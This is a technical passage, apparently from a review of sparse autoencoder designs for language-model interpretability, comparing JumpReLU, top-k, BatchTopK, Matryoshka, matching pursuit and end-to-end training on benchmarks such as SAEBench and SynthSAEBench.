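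JumpReLU and top-k SAEs had more latents that fired very frequently than gated SAEs did. Fewer than 0.06% of latents fired on over 10% of tokens, but that can be almost 80 latents in a dictionary of this width. If 80 latents each fired on 10% of tokens, they would supply an average of 8 active latents per token. The very frequent latents also tended to be harder to interpret. The researchers suggest that penalizing them could bring JumpReLU's reconstruction back toward the level of gated SAEs, so part of JumpReLU's reconstruction advantage may depend on these latents.

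### Sharing the budget across a batch

Gao and colleagues acknowledged that using exactly *k* latents for every token is probably not ideal. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) fixes only the average number per token. The encoder keeps the *n* × *k* largest pre-activations across a batch of *n* activations, so some activations can use more latents than others. The loss, including AuxK, is the same as for top-k SAEs, and gradients again pass only through the latents the encoder keeps.

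After training, whether a latent fires should not depend on the other inputs in the batch. Bussmann and colleagues therefore record the smallest positive activation in each of several batches and use the average as a fixed threshold for all latents.

The comparison of BatchTopK with top-k used SAEs with 3,072 to 24,576 latents on layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, and with 16,384 latents on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. At L0 values of 16, 32 and 64, BatchTopK generally had lower reconstruction error and increased the language model's loss less than top-k did. One BatchTopK SAE activated a single latent for some tokens and more than 80 for others. Many of the tokens with very few active latents were beginning-of-text markers, which carry little information.

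On GPT-2 Small, BatchTopK also beat JumpReLU at every L0. On Gemma 2 2B, it reconstructed activations better than JumpReLU, but its reconstructions increased the model's loss less than JumpReLU's only at an L0 of 16. The comparison may understate JumpReLU's performance, since Bussmann and colleagues trained the SAEs on 1 billion tokens, an eighth of the amount in the JumpReLU study. They did not test interpretability, but expected it to be similar to that of top-k SAEs because the designs are so alike.

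Once training is over, all four designs amount to a JumpReLU encoder with thresholds from different sources.

| Design | Thresholds | What determines them | Penalty for active latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gated | one per latent | gate bias and scale | L1, on gate readings only |
| Top-k | one per activation vector | the *k*th largest reading | none |
| JumpReLU | one per latent | straight-through gradients | L0 |
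| BatchTopK | one for the whole SAE | smallest active readings in training batches | none |

Separate thresholds for each latent can help when some features are weaker than others. Suppose the fourth latent in the example represents a weak feature and its reading of 0.3 for A is correct, while the second latent's reading of 0.4 for B is false. A JumpReLU SAE can learn a threshold of 0.25 for the fourth latent and keep 0.5 for the second, which removes only the false reading. A single threshold low enough to keep the 0.3 would also keep the 0.4.

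BatchTopK is easier to tune because users set its average L0 directly. The JumpReLU study partly matches this with a penalty of λ(L0/*L0_target* − 1)², which produced SAEs with an L0 close to the target on Gemma 2 9B.

### Comparisons since 2024

Later tests confirm that the newer designs reconstruct activations better than standard SAEs. *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (2026) compares standard and top-k SAEs at nearly equal L0, and counts a latent as live if it fires on the evaluation text.

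| Design | L0 | Added loss | Live latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 44 | 0.728 | 74.8% |
| Top-k | 40 | 0.339 | 99.9% |
| Standard | 79 | 0.526 | 75.9% |
| Top-k | 80 | 0.222 | 100% |
| Standard | 336 | 0.176 | 76.4% |
| Top-k | 320 | 0.038 | 66.3% |

Top-k cut the added loss by more than half in each pair. A standard SAE with 224 active latents added 0.259 to the loss, more than the top-k SAE did with 80. But at an L0 of 320, a third of the top-k latents did not fire on the evaluation text, so the design does not always keep more latents in use.

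Differences among the newer designs are smaller and less consistent. In SAEBench, Karvonen and colleagues found a clear order at L0 values below 100, with BatchTopK best, followed by top-k, JumpReLU and gated SAEs, and standard SAEs last of the seven designs tested. Between 100 and 500, most differences nearly vanished, although standard SAEs still did worse. The newer designs also beat standard SAEs on absorption and on three other tests of whether latents separate concepts.

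BatchTopK's lead over top-k did not appear in *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data* (2026). With 32 active latents out of about 32,000 on layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B, the two designs explained 0.680 and 0.681 of the variance. A JumpReLU SAE explained 0.763, but it used about 100 active latents, so its score is not comparable. On synthetic data, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that BatchTopK and JumpReLU performed about equally well. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses mainly JumpReLU for its Qwen3 SAEs.

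Differences in training can outweigh differences in design. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) measures how much damage removing latents does in Gemma-2-2B. In SAEs of equal width with similar training, removing JumpReLU latents did slightly more damage than removing top-k ones, whereas the comparison across models found the opposite. Two JumpReLU SAEs from different sources differed much more, with median damage of 0.51 and 2.06 on a logarithmic scale. One likely reason is that only one of them kept its decoder directions at length 1. Comparing SAEs from two public collections may therefore reveal little about their activation functions.

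### Problems that thresholds do not solve

A threshold can keep or remove a reading distorted by interference but cannot correct it, so O'Neill and colleagues' proof about one-pass encoders still applies to all four designs.

The experimenter also has to choose an L0, either directly or through λ, and too low a value still produces mixed features. The BatchTopK study compared designs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B at L0 values of 16 to 64, far below the range that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimated for that layer, so a design could score higher in that comparison by mixing features more effectively.

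Very high values of *k* make a latent's role harder to identify because its effects are less specific. When Gao and colleagues set *k* to 512 for GPT-2 Small, whose activations have 768 dimensions, many latents fired on a large share of tokens. Removing one of these latents changed the model's predictions for more words than removing a latent from a sparser SAE.

The newer designs are also still trained to reconstruct activations accurately with few active latents, which encourages absorption and hedging. Changing the encoder doesn't add examples of missing features to the training text, or latents to a dictionary that is too narrow.

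## Nested dictionaries, iterative encoders and training on the model's output

Three other designs change more than the activation function. Matryoshka SAEs change the loss so that it falls less when specific latents absorb general ones. Matching pursuit SAEs encode in a series of steps instead of one pass. End-to-end training adds the language model's predictions to the loss, because reconstruction error alone does not show which errors matter for those predictions.

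### Matryoshka SAEs

Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, named their design after Russian nesting dolls. The latents have a fixed order, and the first *m* of them must reconstruct the activation without help from the rest. Training does this for several values of *m* at once and adds up the errors:

$$\sum_{m \in M} \|a - \hat{a}_m\|_2^2$$

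Here *â_m* is the reconstruction from the first *m* latents and the decoder bias. The largest *m* is the full width, so an ordinary SAE is the special case with only that term.

In the earlier example, "animal" has the direction (1, 0), "dog" has the direction (0, 1), and a token about a dog gives the activation (1, 1). Suppose the animal latent comes first and the dog latent second, and training uses the prefixes *m* = 1 and *m* = 2. The table shows what happens for this activation.

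| Dictionary | Animal latent | Error with first latent only | Error with both latents | Active latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absorbed: the dog latent points along (0.71, 0.71) | off | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Intact: the dog latent points along (0, 1) | on, at strength 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

The only reconstruction error in an ordinary SAE's loss is the error with both latents available. That error is zero whether or not the animal latent turns off on dogs, so the absorbed dictionary, in which it does turn off, has a lower loss because it uses fewer active latents. The Matryoshka loss also includes the error with the animal latent alone, and that error doubles if the latent turns off on dogs.

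A strong enough sparsity penalty can still reverse the result. The L1 version adds a separate penalty for each prefix. With the activations held at these values, the loss on a dog is 2 + 1.41λ for the absorbed dictionary and 1 + 3λ for the intact one, so the intact dictionary has the lower loss only if λ is below about 0.63.

The nested loss also encourages hedging, where a general latent's direction includes part of a more specific feature. Suppose a fifth of animals are dogs and the animal latent always fires at strength 1. If it is the only latent, its best direction has an animal component of 1 and a dog component of 0.2. Adding a second prefix to the loss, which includes a dog latent, lowers the best dog component to 0.11, because the dog latent can correct the error on dogs but nothing corrects it on other animals. With five prefixes, the best dog component is 0.05 if the dog latent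 enters at the second prefix and 0.17 if it enters only at the last. There is therefore more hedging in the general latent when the specific latent comes later in the order.

### Results for Matryoshka SAEs

Bussmann and colleagues first tested the Matryoshka SAE on a toy tree of features in 20 dimensions, where a child feature could occur only with its parent. In a standard SAE, the parent latents turned off when their children fired, but in the Matryoshka SAE they stayed on, and the learned directions matched the true ones with only slight mixing.

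The next experiment used a four-layer language model trained on simple children's stories. An ordinary SAE with 300 latents had one that fired on "she", "her", "girl" and female names such as "Lily". In an SAE with 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent no longer fired on "Lily", which had its own latent. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents had both a latent for "Lily" and one for female words that still fired on "Lily".

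The main test used layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. The SAEs had 65,536 latents, a BatchTopK encoder and five prefixes, the smallest containing 2,048 latents. The table compares them with ordinary BatchTopK SAEs at an L0 of 40.

| Measure | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate on first letters | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Latents needed per first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Explained variance | 72% | 70% |

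Absorption fell by a large amount, while explained variance fell by only two percentage points. At higher L0 values, the language model's loss with Matryoshka reconstructions was about the same as with BatchTopK ones. Training took about 50% longer.

The number and weighting of the prefixes control a trade-off between reducing absorption and preserving the language model's loss. When Bussmann and colleagues gave the small prefixes less weight, the loss improved to about the level of BatchTopK, but absorption got worse. Using three prefixes instead of five had a similar effect. Ten prefixes reduced absorption slightly further but hurt loss recovered and automated interpretability much more.

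Matryoshka SAEs showed no clear advantage on small models trained only to play chess or Othello. Researchers know many of these models' features, such as which piece is on which square, so they can check whether an SAE finds them. Matryoshka SAEs did about as well as other designs at low L0 and somewhat worse above about 150. Bussmann and colleagues suggest this may be because an L0 that high is a large fraction of the chess model's 512 dimensions. Another possibility is that board features are less nested than the features Matryoshka training is meant to handle.

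Keeping general latents intact also does not make a dictionary reproducible. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that the nested loss does not guarantee the same useful latents across training runs or sparsity levels.

### Matching pursuit SAEs

O'Neill and colleagues proved that a one-pass encoder cannot recover every combination of features when there are more features than dimensions. Matching pursuit, a classical sparse coding algorithm, avoids this limit by choosing latents one at a time. Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *From Flat to Hierarchical*, built it into an SAE. The encoder starts with the activation as the remainder and repeats three operations:

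- It takes the dot product of the remainder with every decoder direction.
- It selects the latent with the largest dot product and uses that value as the latent's activation.
- It subtracts the latent's contribution, which leaves a new remainder.

The three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart, show what this adds. Suppose feature 1 is present at strength 2 and feature 2 at strength 1. The dot products with the three directions are 1.5, 0 and −1.5. An encoder that computes these dot products only once misses feature 2, because interference from feature 1 cancels it exactly.

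Matching pursuit selects latent 1 with an activation of 1.5 and subtracts its contribution from the input. The three latents' dot products with the remainder are now 0, 0.75 and −0.75, so the next step selects latent 2 with an activation of 0.75. The squared error falls from 0.75 after one step to 0.19 after two. Further steps select the same two latents again and bring their activations closer to the true values of 2 and 1.

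After each step, the remainder is perpendicular to the latent just chosen. Costa and colleagues argue that this suits nested features. Earlier work suggested that general concepts lie in directions perpendicular to those of their more specific versions, while concepts at the same level overlap. If so, an encoder could account for the general concept first and then look for the specific one in the remainder.

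They tested this on 20 synthetic concepts. Eleven were general, and three of those had three more specific children each. Standard and BatchTopK SAEs mixed parents into their children. Matryoshka SAEs separated the levels but gave sibling concepts directions that partly opposed each other. Hedging could cause this, because if the parent latent contains a little of every child, each child's latent has to subtract its siblings' share. Only the matching pursuit SAE recovered both the levels and the relations between siblings, as long as the siblings did not overlap too much.

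On four vision models, including CLIP, matching pursuit SAEs explained more variance at the same L0 than the other designs. Users can also change the number of steps after training, and an extra step never increases the error. A top-k SAE can get worse when *k* changes, because training fits its decoder to one value of *k*.

CLIP represents images and captions in a shared space. When trained on these representations, standard SAEs mostly learned latents that fired only on images or only on captions, while many of the matching pursuit SAE's latents fired on both. Costa and colleagues take this as evidence that some useful features are not linearly accessible. They present the design as a way to test that idea, not as a generally superior SAE. Their main experiments did not use language models.

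### Matching pursuit on a language model

In *Training Matching Pursuit SAEs on LLMs*, David Chanin trained matching pursuit SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and compared them with BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs at L0 values of about 85 and 265. Each SAE had about 32,000 latents and was trained on 300 million tokens.

Matching pursuit had the best reconstruction in every comparison, and Matryoshka had the worst. But when Chanin tested the latents on more than 140 classification datasets, classifiers that used one or 16 latents did notably worse with matching pursuit than with BatchTopK or Matryoshka. Matching pursuit also had much more absorption than BatchTopK, while Matryoshka had the least.

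The dog example suggests why. With the absorbed dictionary, the activation (1, 1) has a dot product of 1 with the animal direction and 1.41 with the merged dog direction. Matching pursuit therefore selects the merged latent, which leaves no remainder, so the animal latent stays off. A standard encoder has to learn the direction (1, −1) to keep the animal latent off when a dog is present. Matching pursuit doesn't need to learn that direction, which makes absorption easier to learn. Chanin also suspects that the more expressive encoder is the cause.

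This conflicts with the result on 20 synthetic concepts, but the language-model test is closer to how researchers use SAEs. That test covered only a few SAEs on one layer, and Chanin says it is not a rigorous analysis. On their synthetic benchmark, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also found that matching pursuit used interference to improve reconstruction without learning the true features.

Matching pursuit is also slow, because every step takes as much computation as a full pass through a standard encoder. Without limits on the number of steps, training could take over 100 hours on one GPU, compared with about two for an ordinary SAE. Limits cut this to about a day. A version that always took 85 steps trained over three times as fast and reconstructed slightly better. None of the matching pursuit SAEs had dead latents, even without an auxiliary loss. Chanin recommends the design to researchers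 who want to improve SAEs, but not as a first choice for interpreting a language model.

### Training on the model's predictions

Squared error treats two errors of equal size as equally bad, even if later layers ignore one of them. End-to-end training corrects this by running the rest of the language model on the SAE's reconstruction and comparing the resulting predictions with the original ones. The measure is the KL divergence:

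$$\mathrm{KL} = \sum_t p_t \ln \frac{p_t}{q_t}$$

where *p_t* is the original probability of token *t* and *q_t* is its probability after the replacement. An error in a direction that later layers ignore leaves the predictions unchanged and adds nothing. If an error of the same size changes the probabilities of two possible tokens from 0.8 and 0.2 to 0.7 and 0.3, it adds 0.026.

Braun and colleagues introduced this approach in 2024, training on KL divergence and squared error together. Squared error is necessary because very different activations can lead to the same predictions, so an SAE trained on KL divergence alone can preserve the model's predictions while reconstructing the activation poorly.

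Karvonen (2025) explains in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* that the method takes a lot of compute. Each training step has to run the whole language model, with and without the SAE, and send gradients back through it. Unlike ordinary training, end-to-end training cannot stop the language model at the SAE's layer, reuse the activations for several SAEs, or shuffle them so that neighboring tokens do not end up in the same batch.

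Karvonen therefore trained SAEs on squared error as usual and added KL divergence only for the last 25 million tokens, a few percent of a typical training run. The loss in this final phase is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\|a - \hat{a}\|_2^2 + \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}\right), \qquad \alpha = \frac{\|a - \hat{a}\|_2^2}{\mathrm{KL}}$$

Training recalculates α for every batch and treats it as a constant when computing gradients. If the squared error is 100 and the KL divergence is 0.2, α is 500. Both terms then equal 100, and the total loss, which is their average, is also 100. Because the total stays on the same scale as before, any sparsity penalty keeps roughly the same relative strength.

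The final phase removed 20–50% of the increase in the language model's loss caused by the reconstructions. For example, an SAE that had raised the loss from 3.0 to 3.5 would now raise it to between 3.25 and 3.4. For top-k SAEs on Gemma-2-2B with 40, 80 or 160 active latents, this approach matched or beat full end-to-end training in about half the time. With 20 active latents it did worse, apparently because 25 million tokens were too few.

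A small correction layer placed after the SAE gave about 60% of the improvement, but adding one after the final phase helped very little, so the effects of the two repairs overlap. Even an update that could change each of the SAE's weight matrices only by a matrix of rank 2 gave more than half of the improvement. Karvonen concludes that much of the added loss comes from a simple error that several methods can correct. A rank-2 change could hardly add many features to the dictionary, so missing features are less likely to explain the part of the loss that was removed.

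### SAEBench

Karvonen and colleagues built SAEBench because researchers had mostly judged new designs by reconstruction at a given L0. They trained over 200 SAEs of seven designs and scored them on eight measures. Three are loss recovered, automated interpretability and absorption, and the other five test whether latents isolate concepts that people have labeled. The absorption measure extends the original one to all layers and counts partial absorption and cases where several latents share the absorbed direction.

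| Test | What the experimenter does | Sign of a good SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing | trains a classifier for a concept, such as sentiment, on one to five latents | high accuracy |
| RAVEL | transfers selected latent activations from "Tokyo" to "Paris" | the model places Paris in Japan but still gives its language as French |
| Spurious correlation removal | takes a classifier that confuses profession with gender and zeroes the latents for gender | better accuracy on profession |
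| Targeted probe perturbation | zeroes the latents for one class | only that class's classifier gets worse |
| Unlearning | sets latents for biology to negative values when they fire | worse answers on hazardous biology, unchanged answers elsewhere |

At L0 from 40 to 200, with 65,536 latents on Gemma-2-2B, Matryoshka SAEs did best on absorption and on every test in the table except unlearning. But they ranked fifth of the seven designs on loss recovered at L0 below 100. Above an L0 of 200, their advantage on concepts often disappeared, and standard SAEs did best when the classifier could use only one latent.

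In designs other than Matryoshka SAEs, increasing the dictionary from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents improved reconstruction, but it also increased absorption and made most of them worse at removing spurious correlations. Matryoshka SAEs generally got better at removing these correlations as they grew, and their absorption rose only slightly. This matters for the gap because a language model probably needs a very wide dictionary.

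Matryoshka SAEs do better on concepts and worse on reconstruction because they limit absorption. Absorption frees active latents for other features, so limiting it makes reconstruction somewhat worse at a fixed L0. But absorption also makes concepts harder to detect and remove. With the absorbed dictionary in the dog example, a classifier that can use only one latent for "animal" fails on dogs, and zeroing the animal latent leaves the animal direction inside the dog latent.

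The tests may also favor the design, because their labels are mostly broad concepts such as gender, profession and language, which the small prefixes are likely to preserve. SAEBench shows much less about rare, specific features, which make up most of a wide dictionary.

The two studies of Matryoshka SAEs are not independent either. They share two authors, and Bussmann and colleagues used SAEBench's tests and its ordinary SAEs for comparison. Both studies concentrate on one layer of one model. On the smaller Pythia-160M, Matryoshka SAEs showed no advantage in removing spurious correlations, which Karvonen and colleagues attribute to that model representing the labeled concepts less well.

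Training on the model's output had mixed results in SAEBench. After Karvonen's final training phase, standard SAEs did better on sparse probing and RAVEL but worse at removing spurious correlations. Top-k SAEs changed less, and they improved on some tests and declined on others. SAEs trained end to end from the start did notably worse on several concept tests, including absorption and RAVEL, even though they affected the language model's loss about as little as the other SAEs did.

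Training on predictions prevents shuffling, so each batch contains many related tokens. This may be one cause, but the scores barely changed when Karvonen made the batches 16 times as large in the final phase. He also suggests that end-to-end SAEs may match the model's computation more closely but human concepts less well. SAEBench could not detect the closer match to the model's computation, since most of its tests start from human labels.

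### Recent open suites

Gemma Scope 2, the largest recent open suite, combines several of these changes. Google DeepMind (2025) announced it that December, with SAEs for every layer of five Gemma 3 models with up to 27 billion parameters. The SAEs use a JumpReLU encoder and Matryoshka training, and a few went through a final training phase that used KL divergence (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025, *Gemma Scope 2*).

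The team says it chose JumpReLU because earlier comparisons had found it slightly better than other designs at balancing sparsity and reconstruction, and because its training method allows a penalty on latents that fire too often. Such latents had been a weakness of the original JumpReLU SAEs. An aggressive version of the new penalty eliminated all latents that fired on more than 10% of tokens.

Google DeepMind uses Matryoshka training because, according to its *Gemma Scope* page, the technique helps SAEs find more useful concepts and resolves flaws in them. McDougall and colleagues are more cautious, and list whether Matryoshka SAEs help with feature splitting as an open problem. They are also less excited about research into new SAE designs than about using SAEs for practical tasks such as debugging strange model behavior.

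The suite also addresses the mismatch between web text and chat. For the chat versions of Gemma 3, the team started from the SAEs for the original models and trained them further on responses the chat models had written. This gives the SAEs examples of chat behavior such as refusals.

JumpReLU was the main choice for the Qwen3 SAEs released in 2026, as it was for Gemma Scope 2. The L0 targets in Gemma Scope 2 range from 10 to 150. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimated that the right L0 for a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B was 200 to 250. If Gemma 3 is similar, even the least sparse SAEs in Gemma Scope 2 would mix some features together.

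## Tests of the designs against known features and random baselines

The toy data in most earlier SAE research was small and simple. Researchers have since built harder synthetic tests and, on real activations, compared trained SAEs with SAEs whose weights are partly random.

### Nested features in a narrow dictionary

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built the standard SynthSAEBench dataset from 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with about 34 active at once. The feature directions are random and nearly perpendicular. The dataset arranges 10,880 of the features in 128 trees, in which every parent has four children. A child can be active only when its parent is, siblings are never active together, and a child's strength rises and falls with its parent's. The most common features occur in up to 40% of activations and the rarest in one in 2,000, so the rarest appear about 100,000 times in the 200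 million training activations.

The average feature has a cosine similarity of about 0.15 with its nearest neighbor. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that a billion features in a model the size of Gemma-2-2B would have about the same nearest-neighbor similarity. This is possible because nearest-neighbor similarity grows very slowly with the number of features, and Gemma-2-2B has three times as many dimensions. Typical interference, √(*k*/*d*), is 0.21, about the same as the earlier estimate for GPT-2 Small.

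They trained SAEs of five designs, each with 4,096 latents, at L0 values from 15 to 45. The table compares the designs. The middle rankings and the last row come from a version with deeper trees, which showed the same overall pattern.

| Design | Explained variance | Match with true directions | F1 of latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matryoshka | poor | best | best, about 0.88 |
| BatchTopK and JumpReLU | middle | middle | middle |
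| Matching pursuit | best | poor | poor |
| Standard | poor | poor | poor |

Anyone who chose among these designs by reconstruction would pick matching pursuit and reject Matryoshka, the design with the most accurate latents.

Chanin later trained 35 SAEs of the same five designs with the recommended settings. Under one-to-one matching, their average similarity to the true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. F1 fell as L0 rose for every design except Matryoshka, whose F1 peaked at an L0 of about 25 to 30. The true L0 is 34, but a dictionary with room for only the 4,096 most common features should need fewer active latents.

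The labeled classifiers reached an F1 of 0.974 on this data. Each one applies a threshold to a linear function of the activation, as an SAE latent does, so an SAE encoder with the classifiers' weights would detect the 4,096 most common features almost perfectly. The inability of one-pass encoders to recover every feature's exact strength therefore doesn't explain why the SAE's F1 is only 0.88. SAE training fails to find the right weights, partly because it has no labels and partly because its loss rewards something other than detecting features correctly.

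Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied crowding by keeping the same features and changing the number of dimensions between 256 and 1,536. Typical interference is 0.36 with 256 dimensions and 0.15 with 1,536. As crowding increased, explained variance fell for every design except matching pursuit, where it rose. However, matching pursuit's directions matched the true ones less well, and its F1 fell.

Matching pursuit can reconstruct activations well from a crowded dictionary even if none of the dictionary's directions is right. By a rough calculation, the best match among 4,096 random directions would remove about 5% of the squared length of whatever is not yet reconstructed in 256 dimensions, but less than 1% in 1,536. Over 25 steps, this would remove roughly 70% of the activation's squared length in the smaller space and 20% in the larger one. One-pass encoders benefit less from crowding because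 they cannot correct for overlaps among the latents they select.

The ranking was stable when Chanin and Garriga-Alonso changed how often features fired and how strongly they were correlated. Varying the strength of each feature had a larger effect. When strengths varied most, standard SAEs matched the true directions best, for reasons the researchers could not explain. F1 fell for every design, because a weak feature is hard to tell from interference. Nobody knows how much feature strengths vary in a language model, so the ranking may not hold there.

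### Independent features and a full-width dictionary

Some of the failure on SynthSAEBench is unavoidable, because 4,096 latents cannot represent 16,384 features separately. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) removed that obstacle by giving each SAE exactly as many latents as there were features. They also set its L0 to the true value and made the features independent, so there were no nested features to cause absorption.

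But the data was much more crowded, with 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and about 20 features active at once. Every feature was equally common in one version, while frequencies in the other ranged from about 0.0003% to 6% of activations. The table shows how many features each design recovered.

| Design | Equal frequencies | Unequal frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| Top-k | 99.9% | 43% |
| BatchTopK | 3 of 3,200 features | 7–9% |
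| JumpReLU | almost none | 7–9% |
| Matryoshka | almost none | 7–9% |

With equal frequencies, the three designs that failed still explained about 67% of the variance. That sounds respectable, but random directions can nearly match it. Suppose the encoder selects the *k* random directions that overlap most with the activation and adds them in proportion to their overlap. If *S* is the sum of their squared cosine similarities to the activation, then with the best common scale the reconstruction explains about

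$$\frac{S}{1+S}$$

of the activation's squared length. The score stays below 1 because each selected direction also adds a component at right angles to the activation. The best 20 of 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions have squared similarities of about 0.08 each, so *S* is 1.6 and the explained share is about 62%. The three designs therefore did only slightly better than an untrained dictionary could have done.

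When features fired with unequal frequencies, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but top-k recovered 43% of the features and the others recovered 7–9%. Almost all the recovered features were common ones. If they were exactly the most common, top-k's would account for about 99% of all firings and the other designs' for 50–59%. So the SAEs missed a smaller share of the firings than of the features, though an auditor looking for something rare would care more about the share of features.

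Korznikov and colleagues attribute the success of top-k to its hard limit on active latents, which leaves training less room to find alternative solutions. The reason cannot be that top-k fits the data better, because the number of active features varies between activations, and BatchTopK allows for this while top-k does not. Barin-Pacela and colleagues also found that top-k SAEs learned unusually accurate directions on small synthetic datasets, so the advantage is probably real on data of this kind.

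A sparse autoencoder can learn accurate directions and still activate the wrong latents. At this dataset's typical interference of 0.45, about 1.3% of inactive features would give a reading above 1, the typical strength of an active feature, producing about 40 false readings alongside 20 real ones. The dataset also has far more features than the roughly 240 that the compressed-sensing estimate allows. Even an encoder with the true dictionary would often select the wrong latents, so this dataset mainly tests whether training finds the directions.

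### Why the rankings differ

Top-k came first in one study, but the other did not include it. The designs that both studies tested ranked differently. Matryoshka SAEs were clearly the best at recovering features in SynthSAEBench but did no better than BatchTopK and JumpReLU on independent features.

Differences between the datasets explain some of this. Matryoshka training keeps general latents intact when more specific ones fire, which helps only if some features are nested. A dictionary with a latent for every feature is less likely to mix features than one with a quarter as many latents. Typical interference was also more than twice as high in the data with independent features.

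These differences cannot be the whole explanation, because Korznikov and colleagues also ran their four designs on SynthSAEBench. The table shows their results with a target of 20 or 100 active latents.

| Design | Explained variance, 20 | Similarity, 20 | Explained variance, 100 | Similarity, 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k | 0.897 | 0.644 | 0.947 | 0.825 |
| JumpReLU | 0.844 | 0.441 | 0.889 | 0.499 |
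| BatchTopK | 0.799 | 0.322 | 0.891 | 0.489 |
| Matryoshka | 0.773 | 0.309 | 0.840 | 0.375 |

Matryoshka came last on the same data that had put it first. The remaining suspects are the score, the width and the training.

Korznikov and colleagues used mean max cosine similarity, while Chanin and Garriga-Alonso matched latents and features one to one. The SAE widths probably differed too. If the average runs over all 16,384 features, 4,096 latents cannot reach a similarity of 0.825, because each latent would have to match four nearly perpendicular features, and its similarity to them could average only about 0.5. So Korznikov and colleagues probably either used much wider SAEs or averaged over latents instead of features. Either way, their figures are not comparable with the original ones.

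The two studies also trained their SAEs differently. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tuned their JumpReLU SAEs for synthetic data. They also found that many Matryoshka latents almost never fired at low L0, because the usual auxiliary loss trains dead latents in the small prefixes on the wrong error. They replaced it with a separate auxiliary loss for each prefix, which helped most at low L0. Korznikov and colleagues instead reused the settings from their own toy data. Dead latents could therefore have lowered their Matryoshka score with 20 active latents, though this is less likely with 100.

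The ranking appears to depend on how the SAEs were trained as well as on their design. For all four designs in the table, similarity improved when L0 rose from 20 to 100, even though the true L0 is 34. An L0 that is too low seems to do more damage than one that is too high, as in the earlier experiments on *Sparse but Wrong*'s toy data.

### Whether the SAE is the bottleneck

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso report that SAEs fail even when every feature is a fixed direction by construction. They conclude that the bottleneck is in the designs and their training, "not in the representation hypothesis". Their conclusion counters a common explanation for SAE failures on language models, which is that the models may not represent features as fixed directions.

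The first half of that conclusion has good support. The classifiers' F1 of 0.974 shows that the common features were readable. The narrow dictionary could have caused the whole shortfall in SynthSAEBench, but the full-width SAEs that Korznikov and colleagues trained failed too. Top-k recovered almost every direction when frequencies were equal, so the task was possible even though the other three designs failed.

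An SAE's failure on linear synthetic data shows that faults in the SAE are enough to produce a gap, but it does not rule out nonlinear structure in a language model's activations that widens the gap. Suppose an SAE had an F1 of 0.88 on the synthetic data and, if someone could measure it, 0.70 on a language model's true features. Faults that also appear on the synthetic data might explain 0.12 of the 0.30 shortfall from a perfect score. The other 0.18 could come from curved features, rarer features, or something that no one has thought to simulate.

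Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge most of this in their discussion of limitations. They assume that features are linear, they do not know how many features a language model has or how strongly these are correlated, and they warn of "unknown unknowns". The size of the shortfall on SynthSAEBench depends on all these choices, so it cannot be used to estimate how much of the real gap comes from the SAE.

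They also point out that SynthSAEBench reproduces several patterns seen on language models. In both settings, for example, Matryoshka SAEs score well on concepts but reconstruct poorly, while matching pursuit SAEs do the reverse. This makes it more plausible that the same faults occur in both settings, but different causes can produce the same pattern. Bhalla and colleagues, for example, obtained redundant, overlapping latents from synthetic data made of curved shapes. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest testing this more directly by building synthetic data under competing hypotheses and comparing how SAEs train on each with how they train on language-model activations.

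### Partly random SAEs on a language model

Without known features, one can still ask how much a trained SAE gains over one that could not have learned the features. Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B and compared them with three handicapped versions:

- In the frozen decoder version, the latents' directions stay at their random starting values, while the encoder learns normally.
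- In the soft-frozen version, each direction can move, but its cosine similarity to its random start has to stay at 0.8 or higher.
- In the frozen encoder version, the encoder directions stay random, and training can change only the thresholds and the decoder.

They chose the soft-frozen version because an SAE can achieve good reconstruction before its decoder directions have moved much. After 5% of its training, one JumpReLU SAE had an explained variance of 0.80, compared with 0.86 at the end, though most of its decoder directions had hardly moved. Ghosh and colleagues compared training budgets and also found that reconstruction was good long before the directions settled.

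In the main results, the handicapped SAEs scored 0.87 on automated interpretability against 0.90 for the trained ones, 0.69 against 0.72 on probing with one latent, and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing facts about cities and other entities. Each handicapped score comes from the version that did best on that test. The next table gives averages over three runs for BatchTopK SAEs with 73,728 latents, about 160 of them active, on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B.

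| Version | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

No handicapped version matches the trained SAE on every measure. The frozen decoder comes close on probing but is far behind on editing, while the soft-frozen decoder comes close on editing but is far behind on probing. Across both models, the trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 comparisons of one-latent probing and 20 of 30 comparisons of editing. Each version had only three runs, so a non-significant difference is weak evidence that two SAEs are equal.

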